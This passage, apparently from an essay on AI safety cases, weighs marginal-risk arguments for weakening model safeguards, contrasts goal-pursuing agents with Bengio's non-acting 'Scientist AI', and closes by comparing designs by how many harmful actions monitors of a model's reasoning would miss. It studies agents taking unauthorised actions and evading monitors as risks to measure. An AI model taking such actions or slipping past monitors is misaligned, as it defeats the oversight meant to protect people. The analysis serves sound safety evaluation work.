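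The argument for such clauses is about marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. Suppose attackers using a rival's unprotected model kill 1,000 people a year. With full safeguards, OpenAI's model adds 2 deaths. With weaker ones, attackers use it to kill 20, which is 18 more. But if OpenAI refuses to help them, some of those attackers will succeed with the rival's model instead. If they would have caused a share u of the 18 deaths anyway, weakening the safeguards adds

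18 × (1 − u)

deaths a year. If u is 90%, that is 1.8 deaths. Strong safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions sound dangerous, so removing a safeguard that prevents almost nothing could do more good than harm.

The result then depends entirely on u, which is very hard to measure. An attacker may not know that the rival's model exists, or may lack the skill to run it. The rival's company may also withdraw or fix it next month. If u is zero, the weaker safeguards cause 18 more deaths, but the total rises by only 1.8%, from 1,002 to 1,020. Someone looking at the percentage could call this insignificant. A more dangerous rival model would make the percentage even smaller, but there would still be 18 more deaths.

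The condition that OpenAI must stay safer than its rival gives limited protection. If OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 50%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to block only 51% and still be safer, though it would then let through 49% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. A third company could use OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify lowering its own. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent the worst of this, but each company would probably assess only its own contribution.

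British nuclear inspectors compare operators against a baseline of relevant good practice, which the most careful operators can raise, whereas a marginal-risk clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard. Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but OpenAI did promise to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic had done so.

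The case for relaxing a safeguard is therefore strongest when the rival's model is freely available to most attackers and nobody can withdraw it, and weak when the rival could still correct the fault. The larger problem is that the company applies the test itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has an internal group assess the remaining risk and advise the company's leaders. Those leaders have a commercial interest in the answer. An independent assessor could at least check the estimate of u before the safeguards changed.

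### A machine that answers but does not act

None of these comparisons tests whether a different kind of AI could do the same work more safely. Most leading companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and several colleagues proposed an alternative, a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are.

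No published safety case appears to compare two fundamentally different AI designs for the same purpose, such as an agent and a Scientist AI. A developer could build one around a specific job, such as finding new drugs. An agent might read the literature, run simulations and order laboratory tests. With a Scientist AI, researchers would ask it which molecules looked promising and order the tests themselves. The developer could then compare how many useful drugs each arrangement found, what it cost, and how often it took unauthorised actions.

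The Scientist AI should do better on unauthorised actions, since it is not supposed to act. It might do no better if a researcher asked it how to make a poison. Someone could also turn it into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a program carry out each answer. A fair comparison would therefore include the people and software around each model. It would also count the drugs that slower research failed to find.

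The main obstacle to comparing the two designs is that the Scientist AI is still largely a proposal, while companies already sell agents. Developers are unlikely to build both at full size just to compare them, but researchers could test small versions on the same limited task. This would at least show whether the loss of usefulness was closer to 5% or 80%.

Developers also face smaller design choices that are easier to compare. Feakins and colleagues suggest that, before development, managers consider the risks of designs that perform better but make a model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI already measures how reliably its monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Suppose one design completes 2% more tasks than another, but monitors catch only 60% of its harmful actions and 95% of the other's. If each design attempted 100 harmful actions a year, the monitors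 would miss 40 from the first and 5 from the second. The developer could put both sets of figures in the safety case, and a reviewer could then ask whether 2% more work was worth 35 more undetected attempts a year.
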